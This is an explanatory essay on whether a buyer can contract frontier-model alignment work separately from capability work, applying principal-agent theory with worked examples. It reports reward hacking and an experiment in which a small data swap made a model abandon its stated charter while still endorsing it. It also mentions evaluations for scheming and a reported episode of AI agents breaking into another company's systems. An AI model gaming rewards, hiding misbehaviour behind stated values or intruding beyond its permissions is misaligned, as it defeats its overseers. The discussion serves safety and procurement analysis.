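# Whether alignment work can be separated from capability work in frontier model development

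## How a frontier model is made and what could be handed to a second contractor

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what current systems can do. It writes text and code, answers questions and, given tools, carries out tasks on a computer. Capability work aims to make a model do more, or do it better or more cheaply. Alignment work aims to make a model pursue what its developers and users intend and avoid harm. "Safety work" usually means alignment work plus protection against misuse. Whether capability and alignment work can be separated matters to whoever pays for a model, because if they can, the buyer can hire a different contractor for each.

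Public bodies already support the development of models of this kind. In June 2026, the European Commission announced the result of its Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition to build an open-source model with more than 400 billion parameters that works in all 24 official EU languages. The prize went to a group of organisations headed by Domyn, an Italian company (*Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). EuroHPC JU, the joint undertaking behind Europe's public supercomputers, offered the winner up to 2.5% of its total computing capacity for one year (EuroHPC JU, 2026). Both announcements describe one project with one winner, and neither mentions a separate contract for alignment.

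A buyer might want a second contractor for alignment because a specialist firm could know more about it than a laboratory chosen for its engineering. The buyer might also fear effort substitution, in which a contractor shifts effort from poorly measured tasks to the ones that determine its pay. This is hard to prevent because the buyer, whom economists call the principal, cannot fully observe what the contractor does. How much of the job a second contractor could take over depends on how a model is made and on who holds what at each stage.

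### From raw text to a released product

A language model's weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Whoever holds them can run the model and alter it. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training, and each later stage starts from the previous stage's checkpoint. Different developers sometimes take on different stages, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, although in practice the stages overlap. Few developers publish the details, but the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence does. Its *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes how a model of 375 billion parameters, close to the size the Commission asked for, was made from start to finish.

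Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computing power. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, and picks up most of its knowledge by doing so. The K2 Team used 15.1 trillion tokens. The laboratory holds the data and the weights. Some developers own their chips, others rent them, and in the European case the public side provides them. The alignment task here is to decide what the model should never read, such as harmful content or instructions for dangerous work. A second contractor could do that filtering, but it would be changing a data mix that the laboratory tunes for its own purposes. The K2 Team chose its mix by predicting benchmark scores at full scale, and settled the main decisions beforehand in small experiments because the full run costs so much. The contractor would therefore need the laboratory to agree to its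 filtering before the run began.

Midtraining continues the same training on a smaller, better-chosen body of text. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a bridge to the later stages that strengthens particular capabilities, including mathematics, coding and the handling of long documents. Developers typically reduce the size of each adjustment to the weights and lengthen the text that the model can take in at once (*Mid-Training of Large Language Models*, 2025). The K2 Team used about 1.9 trillion tokens for this stage, including records of AI agents at work. All of this is capability work, judged by its aim, and the laboratory again holds everything.

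However, one alignment task, called alignment midtraining, is done at the same stage. The developer trains the model on many documents that describe the rules or motives it ought to have. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 190 million tokens about dispatchers of trading ships who follow a charter of rules even when a cheaper choice exists. The researchers then fine-tuned the model (trained it further on a small dataset) with 8,192 examples in which the charter and plain profit-seeking led to the same choice. On new cases where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers swapped 164 of the examples, or 2%, for ones that favoured profit, the figure fell to 13%. In conversation, both versions of the model still endorsed the charter at about the same rate. The setting is artificial, and the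 researchers caution that frontier companies may do their midtraining differently. Still, the experiment suggests that the value of this work depends heavily on what somebody does to the model afterwards.

Post-training comes next and includes most of the familiar alignment tasks. Developers give the model worked examples to imitate. They ask people to compare answers and train the model to produce the kind people prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They also set tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems or code, and reward success. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, developers typically alternate between applying these techniques and testing the model until it meets its specification. In the training loop, the model repeatedly produces outputs, receives scores and has its weights updated. The laboratory holds the loop's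 data, scoring code and checkpoints.

The K2 Team's post-training took 13.3 days. The team trained five specialist copies of the model by reinforcement learning, merged them into one in a few minutes, then looked for remaining gaps and closed them with a final round of worked examples. Four of the specialists were for search, knowledge work, tool use and scientific reasoning. The fifth learned both to follow instructions and to abstain, so a buyer with two contractors would have trouble deciding which one should train it. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks also creates the alignment task of detecting reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. The K2 Team ran an audit for it.

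Outside workers already supply human judgements and adversarial attacks on the model at this stage. Anthropic says in the system card for its model Claude Opus 5 (the test report published with the model) that it engages workers through data-work platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. The card presents the training itself as a single process for producing an assistant that behaves according to the values in a written constitution, without separate parts for usefulness and safety.

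Testing runs alongside all of this. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (NPR, 2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes a cycle of tests, fixes and more tests before a developer decides on release. The alignment tasks include looking for deception, unrequested actions and willingness to help with crimes. These tasks require access to more than the finished model. Anthropic, for example, took snapshots of Claude Opus 5 at various points in training and ran some tests on a "helpful-only" version to see what the model could do without safeguards. It ran most of the tests in-house. The K2 Team measured capability throughout development and fed the findings back into training, whereas its account places the safety check at the very end, when it is easy to hand to another firm but too late to change much.

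At deployment the developer connects the model to other software and opens it to users. Some safety work at this stage does not change the weights. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights; Fable 5, the version for general access, has additional safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. A second contractor could plausibly build such safeguards, since it would not have to change the training. This arrangement suits a model that stays on its developer's servers, but it suits the European model less well because anyone who downloads open weights can run them without the safeguards.

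### Sorting work by aim or by effect

The definitions above distinguish capability work from alignment work by purpose. This is how people in the field mostly use the words, and it lets a buyer write a statement of purpose, but it does not sort techniques into two lists. Richard Ngo's *Defining alignment research* (2024) argues that "alignment" and "capabilities" are primarily properties of AI systems, and that applying the terms to research causes trouble. RLHF makes a model both more obedient and better at completing tasks. Methods for supervising models on work that people struggle to check will catch misbehaviour and also help clean the data for the next model. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, lets researchers inspect a model and may let them draw more capable behaviour out of it.

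Ngo adds that researchers disagree about which effects are good because they disagree about where the danger lies. He proposes a spectrum on which work is closer to the alignment end the more it focuses on worst-case behaviour and on explaining how a model thinks. RLHF falls between plain scaling and defence against attacks. The spectrum may help a researcher choose projects, but it doesn't tell a procurement officer where to divide the work. Defining alignment work by its aim also makes the definition depend on the intentions of whoever does the work. By this definition, a laboratory that trains a more powerful model to study its safety is doing alignment work, even though it is also increasing capability.

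Other researchers think measurement can settle the matter. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) treat a gain in general capability as a possible side effect of safety research, which researchers should check for and report alongside the safety result. By this standard, a new method that detects hidden triggers in a model more reliably without changing the model's general accuracy counts as a safety advance, regardless of intent.

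Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, turned a related idea into a procedure for judging benchmarks. They put the scores of many models on a dozen capability benchmarks into a matrix *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and standardised the columns. They then found the first principal component, PC₁, which is the direction along which the models differ most. The capability score of model *i* is its position along that direction:

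capability score of model *i* = (*B* · PC₁)ᵢ

For chat models, this one number captured about 71% of the variation in the scores. The researchers then computed the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark. They counted a correlation below 40% as low, a sign that the benchmark measures something other than general capability.

The benchmarks then called alignment benchmarks did badly on this test. MT-Bench, in which a language model grades conversations by standards close to human preference, correlated with capability at 78.7%, and Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models, at 62.1%. Capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. The test therefore found hardly any separation between safety and capability in the measures that preference training is meant to improve. The models were from the generation of Llama 3 and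 Mixtral, and the figures may have changed since. A correlation across finished models also describes the benchmark, and is little evidence of how a particular piece of work changed a particular model. Measuring that change requires testing the same model's safety and capability before and after the work.

This matters to a buyer because a contract has to name the work before anyone has done it. Ren and colleagues found it hard to predict which benchmarks would be independent of capability. Measurement can therefore sort results fairly well and still be of limited use for dividing up tasks in advance. The forum post *Deconfusing "Capabilities vs. Alignment"* sensibly suggests asking the question about one technique at a time, because "alignment" is too broad a category to reason about and even "interpretability" may be.

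### How far apart the two parties could stand

The mildest form of separation is a separate safety team inside one firm. The team has its own managers and perhaps its own budget, but it shares an employer, a computing cluster and the model weights with everyone else. The buyer signs one contract and relies on the firm's internal organisation.

A second contractor could instead work on the developer's premises and inside its systems, with its own contract and its own people. The closest existing examples are the embedded evaluators of late 2026. In October, Anthropic began giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic also works with the consultancy Accenture, which it pays directly and with which it already ran a joint business group (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have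 a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the terms short of the employee-level access that its chief executive had promised. These outsiders assess and report on risks, and the announcements do not give any of them a role in training. The arrangements therefore show that a developer will admit outsiders, but not whether outsiders could do the alignment work itself.

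With remote access, the second contractor works through an interface that the developer controls. It might send prompts, return preference data or order a training run without holding the weights. The data-work platforms work this way to a limited extent.

The outside examiner who sees only finished models is the furthest away. Until recently, outside tests often took place on the final checkpoint, shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo, whose business includes such tests and which has an interest in deeper access, points out that they could not have caught the July 2026 episode in which OpenAI's internal agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Apollo's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists claims that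 a developer should be able to support, including that training never gave the model an incentive to subvert its developers. A finished model offers little evidence about that. This examiner is the most independent of the four parties, but can only judge the results of others' alignment work.

The choice among these arrangements depends mostly on three questions about the task. The first is whether the task also raises capability. If it does, the laboratory has its own reasons to do the work, and a second contractor will be changing the same thing that the first is paid to improve. The second is whether the task needs the training loop. A filter around a finished model does not, but preference training happens almost entirely inside the loop, so a firm doing it needs some form of access to the laboratory's systems. The third is whether anyone can measure the result and credit it to one party.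 Suppose that one firm had supplied the charter documents in the experiment by Baines and colleagues and another had supplied the 8,192 examples. A test of the finished model would have shown 13%, and the buyer would have had to find 164 examples in the second firm's data to learn why.

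## Why pay for capability can draw effort away from safety

A buyer can fairly easily write capability into a contract by naming benchmarks, or languages the model must handle, and paying more for better scores. Safety is harder to specify because much of what the buyer wants is the absence of behaviour that may never show up in a test. If a contractor does both capability and safety work but its pay depends only on capability, it is likely to shift effort away from safety, even when nobody is dishonest.

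The standard analysis of the problem is Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). One of its examples is a dispute over whether to base schoolteachers' pay on pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of whatever the tests covered, and preferred a fixed salary. The paper works out when the opponents are right. It also considers having different teachers teach the tested and untested skills, which is the same remedy as hiring a second contractor for alignment.

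### One task and a noisy measure

The simplest case is a contractor with a single task. It chooses an amount of effort *e*, which the buyer cannot see. The buyer sees only a result *x* = *e* + ε, where ε is noise, such as luck or errors in the test. The buyer then pays

pay = α*x* + β

Here β is a fixed sum and α is the bonus rate, the amount paid for each extra unit of measured result. Economists call incentives high-powered when α is large and low-powered when it is small or zero.

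Many real contracts instead pay a lump sum for reaching a target. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) explains why linear pay is better in theory. A salesperson with a monthly target will push sales into the next month once she has reached it, or once she knows that she can't. If every sale earns the same amount, she gains nothing by delaying. Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1987 that, under some special assumptions about the worker's attitude to risk, linear pay is the best contract when the worker can watch the results accumulate and adjust her effort. An AI developer is in a similar position, since it can run the buyer's benchmarks throughout training, as the K2 Team did with its own.

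The contractor dislikes uncertain pay. Its certainty equivalent is the sure sum that it would accept in place of the contract:

certainty equivalent = α*e* + β − *C*(*e*) − ½*r*α²σ²

*C*(*e*) is the cost of effort to the contractor, σ² is the variance of the noise, and *r* measures the contractor's dislike of risk. The last term is the cost of risk to the contractor, which grows with the square of the bonus. The buyer pays this cost, because the contractor won't sign unless the fixed sum covers it.

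Both parties therefore want the bonus that makes their combined surplus as large as possible. If each unit of effort is worth 1 to the buyer, that bonus is

α = 1 / (1 + *rσ²C″*)

where *C″* is the rate at which an extra unit of effort becomes costlier as effort rises. Without noise the contractor receives the full value of its work. More noise, more dislike of risk or a more steeply rising cost all reduce the bonus.

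### Two tasks, one of them measured

The contractor now chooses capability effort *t*₁ and safety effort *t*₂. The work is worth *B*(*t*₁, *t*₂) to the buyer and costs the contractor *C*(*t*₁, *t*₂). The buyer has a noisy measure of capability and no measure of safety. Subscripts on *B* and *C* denote partial derivatives, so *B*₂ is the marginal value of safety effort and *C*₂ is its marginal cost.

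The most important of these is *C*₁₂, the amount by which extra effort on one task raises the cost of extra effort on the other. If it is positive, the tasks are cost substitutes, as they are for a team with a fixed number of working hours. If it is negative, they are cost complements, and work on one makes work on the other easier. For example, engineers who know the training code from capability work might need less time to find a safety problem in it.

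The model also depends on the contractor doing some safety work without being paid for it. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy work up to a limit and need incentives only beyond it. This assumption matters because, as Acemoglu (2024) points out in his MIT lecture slides, *Career Concerns and Multitasking*, a worker who always finds the unmeasured task burdensome will not do it.

Given a bonus α on capability, the contractor increases capability effort until the last unit costs it α. It increases safety effort until the last unit costs it nothing, since nobody pays for that unit. These two conditions tie the efforts together. Each extra unit of capability effort changes safety effort by −*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂, which is a loss if the tasks are substitutes. A careful buyer counts this loss when it sets the bonus, and stops raising the bonus when the net gain from more effort no longer covers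 the extra price of risk. The result is Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus:

α = (*B*₁ − *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / (1 + *r*σ²(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂))

The numerator is *B*₁, the value of more capability effort, minus the value of the safety effort it displaces. When the two kinds of effort are cost complements, *C*₁₂ is negative, so the subtraction becomes an addition and the buyer should pay a larger bonus than the value of capability alone would justify.

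The denominator plays the same role as in the one-task case. The expression in brackets measures how little capability effort responds to a bonus once the contractor has readjusted its safety effort. When it is large, the buyer has to make the contractor bear a lot of risk to get a little more effort, so the best bonus is small.

The loss of safety effort reduces the best bonus even when the laboratory doesn't care about risk, which may be nearly true of a large laboratory on one contract. Setting *r* to zero reduces the denominator to 1 but leaves the numerator unchanged. The numerator can also be zero or negative if safety is valuable enough and the two tasks compete strongly enough. A negative bonus would be a fine for good benchmark scores. If the contractor can freely lower its scores, such a fine is useless and the best bonus is zero, so a buyer can be right to pay nothing extra for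 a task that it values and can measure perfectly.

### A worked example

Suppose that the contractor's cost is

*C* = ½*t*₁² + ½*t*₂² + *d*·*t*₁*t*₂ − *t*₁ − *t*₂

The squared terms make each extra unit of effort costlier than the one before. The last two terms represent willingness to work unpaid. The number *d* is *C*₁₂, so a positive *d* makes the tasks substitutes and a negative *d* makes them complements. Let each unit of effort on either task be worth 1 to the buyer, and let *r*σ² equal 1. The contractor's two conditions then give

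*t*₁ = (1 − *d* + α) / (1 − *d*²)

*t*₂ = (1 − *d* − *d*α) / (1 − *d*²)

and the formula for the best bonus becomes α = (1 − *d*) / (2 − *d*²). The table gives the results for *d* = 0.5 and *d* = −0.5. Surplus is the value of the work minus the contractor's cost and the price of risk.

| Arrangement | Capability bonus | Capability effort | Safety effort | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One contractor, substitutes (*d* = 0.5) | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
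| | 0.29 (best) | 1.05 | 0.48 | 2.10 |
| | 0.50 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.04 |
| | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 1.50 |
| One contractor, complements (*d* = −0.5) | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| | 0.50 | 2.67 | 2.33 | 6.71 |
| | 0.86 (best) | 3.14 | 2.57 | 6.86 |
| Two contractors, no cost interaction | 0.50 (best) | 1.50 | 1.00 | 3.25 |

When the tasks are substitutes, a bonus of 0.5 doubles capability effort and halves safety effort. A bonus of 1, which pays the contractor the full value of capability, eliminates safety work and leaves the parties worse off than a fixed fee would. The best bonus adds only about 0.10 to the surplus. A buyer who isn't sure how strongly the tasks compete would lose little by paying a fixed fee and could lose much more by paying a large bonus.

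When the tasks are complements, the same bonus of 0.5 raises safety effort from 2 to 2.33, even though nobody pays for safety. The sign of *d* therefore determines whether a capability bonus reduces safety effort.

The best bonus also depends on how much the buyer values safety. If safety effort is worth 2 per unit instead of 1 and *d* is 0.5, each unit of capability effort displaces safety work of equal value, so the best bonus is zero.

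In the last row of the table, separate contractors do the two jobs. The capability contractor receives a bonus of 0.5, the same as in the single-task case, and works 1.5 units. The safety contractor receives a fixed fee and works the 1 unit it is willing to do without a bonus. The surplus of 3.25 is well above the 2.10 available when one contractor does both jobs and the tasks are substitutes, but less than half of the 6.86 available when they are complements.

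The 3.25 depends on the assumption that hiring a second firm removes the cost interaction, whether that interaction was good or bad. The split gets its whole advantage from this assumption, since setting *d* to zero for a single contractor gives exactly the same efforts and surplus. The assumption is reasonable if the tasks competed for one team's hours, but much less so if they compete because both change the same weights. In that case, one firm's work still makes the other's harder, and the interaction becomes a spillover between two companies.

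The example also leaves out the cost of hiring a second firm. Each contractor must earn at least what it could earn elsewhere, so in the case of substitutes, the split stops being worthwhile once the second firm could earn more than about 1.15 elsewhere, the difference between 3.25 and 2.10. The safety contractor must also care about safety. A firm with the same rising cost of effort but no willingness to work unpaid would accept the fixed fee and do nothing, and the surplus would fall to 1.75.

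### Paying for a poor measure of safety

Buyers have some measures of safety, though often bad ones. Holmström describes two ways to get more effort on a task that is hard to measure. The buyer can pay for results on the measure it has, even a poor one, or it can reduce the bonus on the competing task, which makes the neglected task relatively more attractive.

We can add a safety test to the example with *d* = 0.5. Its errors have four times the variance of the capability test's errors and are unrelated to them. Holmstrom and Milgrom's general formula for several measured tasks then gives a bonus of about 0.17 on safety and 0.33 on capability. Safety effort rises from 0.48 to 0.67 and the surplus from 2.10 to 2.17. The capability bonus can rise from 0.29 because the safety bonus keeps some effort from shifting to capability. A small bonus can therefore be worthwhile even when it is based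 on an unreliable test.

A measure can also be bad because the contractor can raise it without doing the work. Holmström models this with a result that depends equally on useful effort and manipulation, although the buyer values only the useful effort. Even without noise, a higher bonus increases both, so the buyer pays partly for worthless results. Capability and safety measures both have this weakness. For example, a contractor might train a model on questions very like those in a capability benchmark, which would raise the score faster than the model's usefulness.

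### When the best contract has no bonus

Holmstrom and Milgrom's Proposition 1 describes a case in which the buyer should pay only a fixed sum. In their example, a homeowner hires a builder for a renovation and can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. The proposition makes two assumptions. The first is that how burdensome the builder finds the work depends only on total effort, not on how it is divided between tasks. The second is that the job is worth nothing to the owner without the unmeasured qualities.

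With fixed pay, the builder works until the work stops being pleasant and doesn't mind how those hours are divided, so the owner can ask for the best division. With any bonus for speed, the next hour always earns more if the builder spends it on speed. The builder then neglects quality entirely, and the job becomes worthless. A penalty for speed fails too, since the builder then ignores the schedule and works fewer hours in total. The result doesn't depend on the builder's attitude to risk.

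A public body that could not release an unsafe model at any level of capability would come close to meeting the second assumption. The first is more doubtful, because capability and alignment specialists in a laboratory can't necessarily swap jobs hour for hour, and some of their work may help the other task. When effort shifts only partly, as in the worked example, a small bonus can still be right.

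A fixed fee removes only the rewards the buyer controls. Holmström observes that career concerns, meaning the wish to impress present and future employers, distort effort much as bonuses do, because some results are more visible than others. A laboratory on a fixed fee may still want to rank high on public leaderboards to attract its next customer.

Ownership also affects how effort is divided. In Proposition 2, Holmstrom and Milgrom compare an employee with an independent contractor who owns an asset whose value is hard to measure, such as customers' goodwill. The employee should receive a fixed wage. The contractor should receive a strong bonus for current output, because otherwise they would spend too much effort on their own asset. A laboratory that keeps the rights to its model is closer to the contractor, but the model's future sales depend on both its capability and the laboratory's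 reputation for safety, so ownership could draw effort toward either one.

The paper's results on outside work suggest that fixed fees also require limits on what else the contractor may do. The weaker the bonus, the stricter those limits should be, because any private project competes with a task that earns nothing extra. An employer can forbid outside work during office hours, but a public buyer would find it harder to stop a commercial laboratory from moving its researchers to its own products.

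### Evidence from other industries

The distortion is well documented. Holmström thinks pressure for results probably contributed to BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The company encouraged its exploration arm to be more aggressive. Successful exploration is easy to measure, but it is harder to monitor how strictly staff follow safety rules, and a short delay in repairing a backup system can seem almost harmless at the time. At Wells Fargo, some branch managers under daily sales targets opened accounts without their customers' knowledge. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, and it paid $185 million in penalties.

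Acemoglu lists other cases. The worst is from Colombia, where strong incentives for the military led soldiers to murder civilians and dress them as guerrillas. He also gives evidence that bonuses can work as intended. Productivity at a large auto glass installer rose by 35% after it switched from fixed salaries to paying per piece, although some of the rise may have come from a change in who worked there. That job is close to the single-task case, in which output is easy to count.

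The finer predictions have less support. According to the basic theory, jobs with noisier results should have weaker bonuses, but Acemoglu cites work by the economist Canice Prendergast that found little association between the riskiness of a job and the type of contract. The formulas are therefore more useful for predicting the direction of an effect than for setting a bonus rate.

The closest evidence on the choice between kinds of contractor comes from research on sales forces. Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein studied electronics companies that used employed salespeople in some districts and independent representatives in others. Holmstrom and Milgrom report that the best predictor of employment was the difficulty of measuring individual sales. Employees earned fixed wages and could not sell other manufacturers' products, whereas independents were paid by commission and could. This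 fits the multitask theory well, but it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be, because Holmstrom and Milgrom built their model partly to explain findings of this kind.

### Dividing tasks between two contractors

The last part of the 1991 paper models job design with two identical workers who share a very large number of small tasks. The buyer decides who does what and sets a bonus for each worker on each task. Each worker's cost depends only on total effort, and the measurement errors are unrelated.

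Proposition 5 holds that the buyer should never make two workers responsible for the same task, meaning that both workers' pay depends on its result. If they share a group of tasks, the buyer could instead give each task entirely to one worker, dividing the tasks so that each worker keeps the same total workload. The same work gets done, but each worker bears the risk of fewer results, so the buyer pays less to compensate for risk. Holmström offers this as one possible reason for the familiar rule that a single person should answer for a job.

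The proposition is a reason for a buyer of an AI model not to pay two firms a bonus on the same overall score, because each firm would then bear the risk of the whole result, including the other's mistakes. It is also a reason to avoid a vague division of labour in which both firms are partly responsible for, say, the model's honesty.

Propositions 6 and 7 cover how to divide tasks between the two identical workers. Unless all the tasks are equally easy to measure, one worker should have a lighter workload than the other. That worker should receive all the tasks that are hardest to measure, and the other should receive all the easiest. The worker with the hard-to-measure tasks then has weaker incentives as well as less work.

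A worker who can move effort freely between tasks will put it wherever the bonus is highest. To get the worker to do every task, the buyer must pay the same rate for each, after adjusting for the units of measurement. If one task is hard to measure accurately, that common rate becomes expensive, and the buyer has to lower it even for the tasks that are easy to measure.

Suppose a buyer divides four tasks between two contractors and needs effort on all four. Two tasks are easy to measure, with *r*σ² of 0.1, and two are hard to measure, with *r*σ² of 0.9. Each contractor's cost is half the square of its total effort, and each unit of effort is worth 1. If each contractor has one easy and one hard task, the best common bonus is 0.5 for both contractors and the total surplus is 0.50. If one contractor has both easy tasks and the other has both hard ones, the best bonuses are about 0.83 and 0.36,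 and the total surplus rises to about 0.60.

These propositions support specialisation, but they divide work by whether the buyer can measure it, not by whether it is capability or alignment. A buyer can count how often a model complies with a fixed list of harmful requests, so that safety work could go to a contractor on a strong bonus. Giving good advice on open-ended questions is a capability, but it is hard to score. A contract that paid a fixed fee for everything called "alignment" and a bonus for everything called "capability" would therefore follow the theory only where the alignment work was hard to measure and the capability work was easy to measure.

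### What the grouping model leaves out

Holmstrom and Milgrom call this part of their work "a first pass". They acknowledge that the model exaggerates how freely tasks can be sorted into groups, because tasks such as producing output and maintaining quality cannot always be separated. A worker on piece rates can always hurry and give less attention to detail, and a second worker cannot supply the missing attention afterwards. The same difficulty would arise if safety depended on how carefully the capability contractor prepared its data or checked its scoring code.

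The tasks in the paper's model are also tiny, so the buyer can rearrange them without changing anyone's workload. The work on a frontier model comes in a few large pieces. The paper notes that when tasks are large and differ in size, the need to spread the workload evenly may reverse some of its conclusions. It also assumes that measurement errors are unrelated, whereas two firms working on one frontier model would often share the same good or bad luck.

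For alignment, the grouping model's most important omission is cost complements. The model assumes that all tasks are equal substitutes in the worker's cost, which rules out cases where keeping two tasks together lowers the cost of both. This omission could matter a lot, since in the worked example one contractor with complementary tasks produced more than twice the surplus of two separate ones. Propositions 5 to 7 describe how to divide tasks already known to compete, so they are not evidence that alignment and capability work should be separated.

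Tasks can also be complements in what they produce, but this does not have the same effect. Capability may make safety more valuable to the buyer, for instance because a capable model with poor safeguards can do more damage. The bonus formula includes the value of a little more effort on each task, *B*₁ and *B*₂, and the interaction between the tasks in the contractor's cost, *C*₁₂, but not their interaction in *B*. A buyer might well argue that a frontier model needs both qualities to be useful, and still have no reason to expect a contractor paid for one to supply the other. The buyer would need evidence that doing the capability work lowers the cost of the safety work for the same people.

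## When one contractor should do both tasks

A common rule in contract design is to give one contractor the tasks that help each other and to give competing tasks to different contractors. The worked example above follows this rule. But tasks can help each other in different ways. Safety work may take less effort for people who also do the capability work. Careful work at one stage may save money at the next, whoever does it. Success at one stage may make later effort more effective. Economists have modelled all of these cases, and in some of them the rule is wrong. They have also found that one contractor can be the better choice when tasks compete.

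### When the buyer can only measure the joint result

Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument for dividing tasks assumes that each task has its own measure. A buyer of an AI model may have only one measure for both tasks. Suppose that civil servants use the finished model for a month and grade how well it serves them. A poor grade could come from weak reasoning or from needless refusals, and the buyer would have to base both contractors' pay on that one grade.

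Itoh (1993), in *Job design, delegation, and cooperation*, a working paper published the following year, analyses this situation. The buyer sees only

*x* = *t*₁ + *t*₂ + ε

where *t*₁ and *t*₂ are again the efforts on the two tasks and ε is noise. A contractor who does both tasks has the cost

*C* = ½*ct*₁² + ½*ct*₂² + *dc*·*t*₁*t*₂

and a contractor who does only one task pays ½*ct*² for it. The number *d* lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the tasks don't affect each other, and at 1 the cost depends only on total effort. The tasks therefore never help each other, and a buyer who could see effort would hire two contractors whenever *d* was above zero. Unlike the contractor in the earlier example, these contractors do nothing without a bonus.

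Let *c* equal 1, and let *r*σ² equal 1 as before. With two contractors, each receives a bonus α on the joint result and works α units. Each bears all the noise in that result, so the buyer pays for the same risk twice:

surplus with two contractors = 2α − α² − α²

The best bonus is 0.5, which gives a surplus of 0.5. A single contractor with the bonus α does *A*α units of work in total, where *A* = 2/(1 + *d*), and the buyer pays for the risk once:

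surplus with one contractor = *A*α − ½*A*α² − ½α²

The best bonus is now *A*/(*A* + 1), and the surplus is *A*²/(2(*A* + 1)), which is 0.67 when *d* is 0. With the old bonus of 0.5, a single contractor would do the same work as the two firms and save the buyer one risk payment of 0.125, so the buyer can afford a larger bonus. As *d* rises, the single contractor finds it harder to do both jobs. The surplus falls to 0.5, the same as with two firms, when *d* is about 0.24, and to 0.38 when *d* is 0.5. One contractor is therefore better when *d* is below about 0.24, even though the tasks compete.

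The threshold rises with the noise. If *r*σ² is 0.1, one contractor is better when *d* is below 0.05. If *r*σ² is 4, the threshold is 0.35, and with still more noise it approaches √2 − 1, or about 0.41. A buyer with a very unreliable grade should therefore accept more competition between the tasks before hiring a second firm. When *d* is above 0.41, two firms are better however unreliable the grade is.

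The comparison changes if the buyer replaces the grade with a separate test for each task. If each test has half the grade's variance and the tests' errors are unrelated, the surplus with a single contractor stays the same, because the two tests together contain as much noise as the grade did. The surplus with two firms rises from 0.5 to 0.67, because each firm now bears only the noise in its own result. Any competition between the tasks is then a reason to split them, which agrees with the 1991 paper. Itoh remarks in a footnote that the paper's qualitative results also hold when each task has a contractible measure. That isn't true in this simple case, so it must depend on a richer set-up.

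In this symmetric example, separate tests are worth 0.17 to a buyer who splits the work between two contractors and nothing to a buyer who doesn't. The buyer who splits the work would lose much of that value with alignment benchmarks as weak as those Ren and colleagues examined. If a safety score mostly follows general capability, that buyer has something close to one joint grade for both contractors.

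A joint grade also weakens the advice never to make two contractors responsible for one task, because a contractor with a bonus on the overall result already has a reason to improve the other's part. If *d* is 0.5 and the bonus is 0.5, a contractor who may work on both tasks does 0.67 units of work instead of 0.5. Itoh finds that sharing tasks is worthwhile unless the tasks are perfect substitutes. A buyer who pays two firms on one grade should therefore let each firm work on the other's problems where possible.

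Itoh considers a third possibility, in which the buyer does one task itself, as a public body with its own AI safety institute might. The buyer needs no bonus to motivate its own staff, but each share of the result it promises to the contractor reduces its own gain from working. With the same numbers as before, the best bonus for the contractor is one third and the surplus is 0.67. This equals the highest surplus possible with a single contractor when *d* is 0, and exceeds it when *d* is higher. The comparison assumes that the buyer is as good at the task as a contractor would be. It also depends on the level of noise, because contractors should do all the work when the joint result is easy to measure.

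### When work at one stage changes the cost of the next

Governments have long faced a similar choice over hospitals, schools and prisons. Under traditional procurement, one firm builds the facility and another runs it, while in a public-private partnership one consortium does both. Hart (2003) and Bennett and Iossa (2006) studied cases in which the parties cannot write the important improvements into a contract and must bargain over them later. They concluded that the government should combine the jobs when better building lowers the cost of running the facility, and separate them when it raises that cost.

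Martimort and Pouyet, in *Build It or Not*, reach the same conclusion with ordinary bonus contracts. The builder's effort *e*₁ improves quality, which the government can measure with some noise. The operator's effort *e*₂ reduces the running cost, and so may the builder's:

running cost = constant − *e*₂ − δ*e*₁ + noise

Here δ is the spillover. It is positive if, for example, a well-designed building is easier to maintain. It is negative if an innovative design forces the operator to learn new procedures.

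A separate builder paid a bonus *a* for each unit of quality works until another unit of effort costs it *a*. Its pay doesn't depend on the running cost, so it has no reason to consider how its work affects that cost. The government can allow for this spillover by raising *a*, but it must then pay the builder more for bearing risk.

Now let one firm do both jobs and receive a further bonus α for each unit of running cost saved. An extra unit of building effort then earns *a* through quality and δα through the lower running cost, so the firm chooses

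*e*₁ = *a* + δα

If δ is positive, the bonus for cheap operation also motivates careful building, so the government can reduce the quality bonus. If δ is negative, each bonus works against the other.

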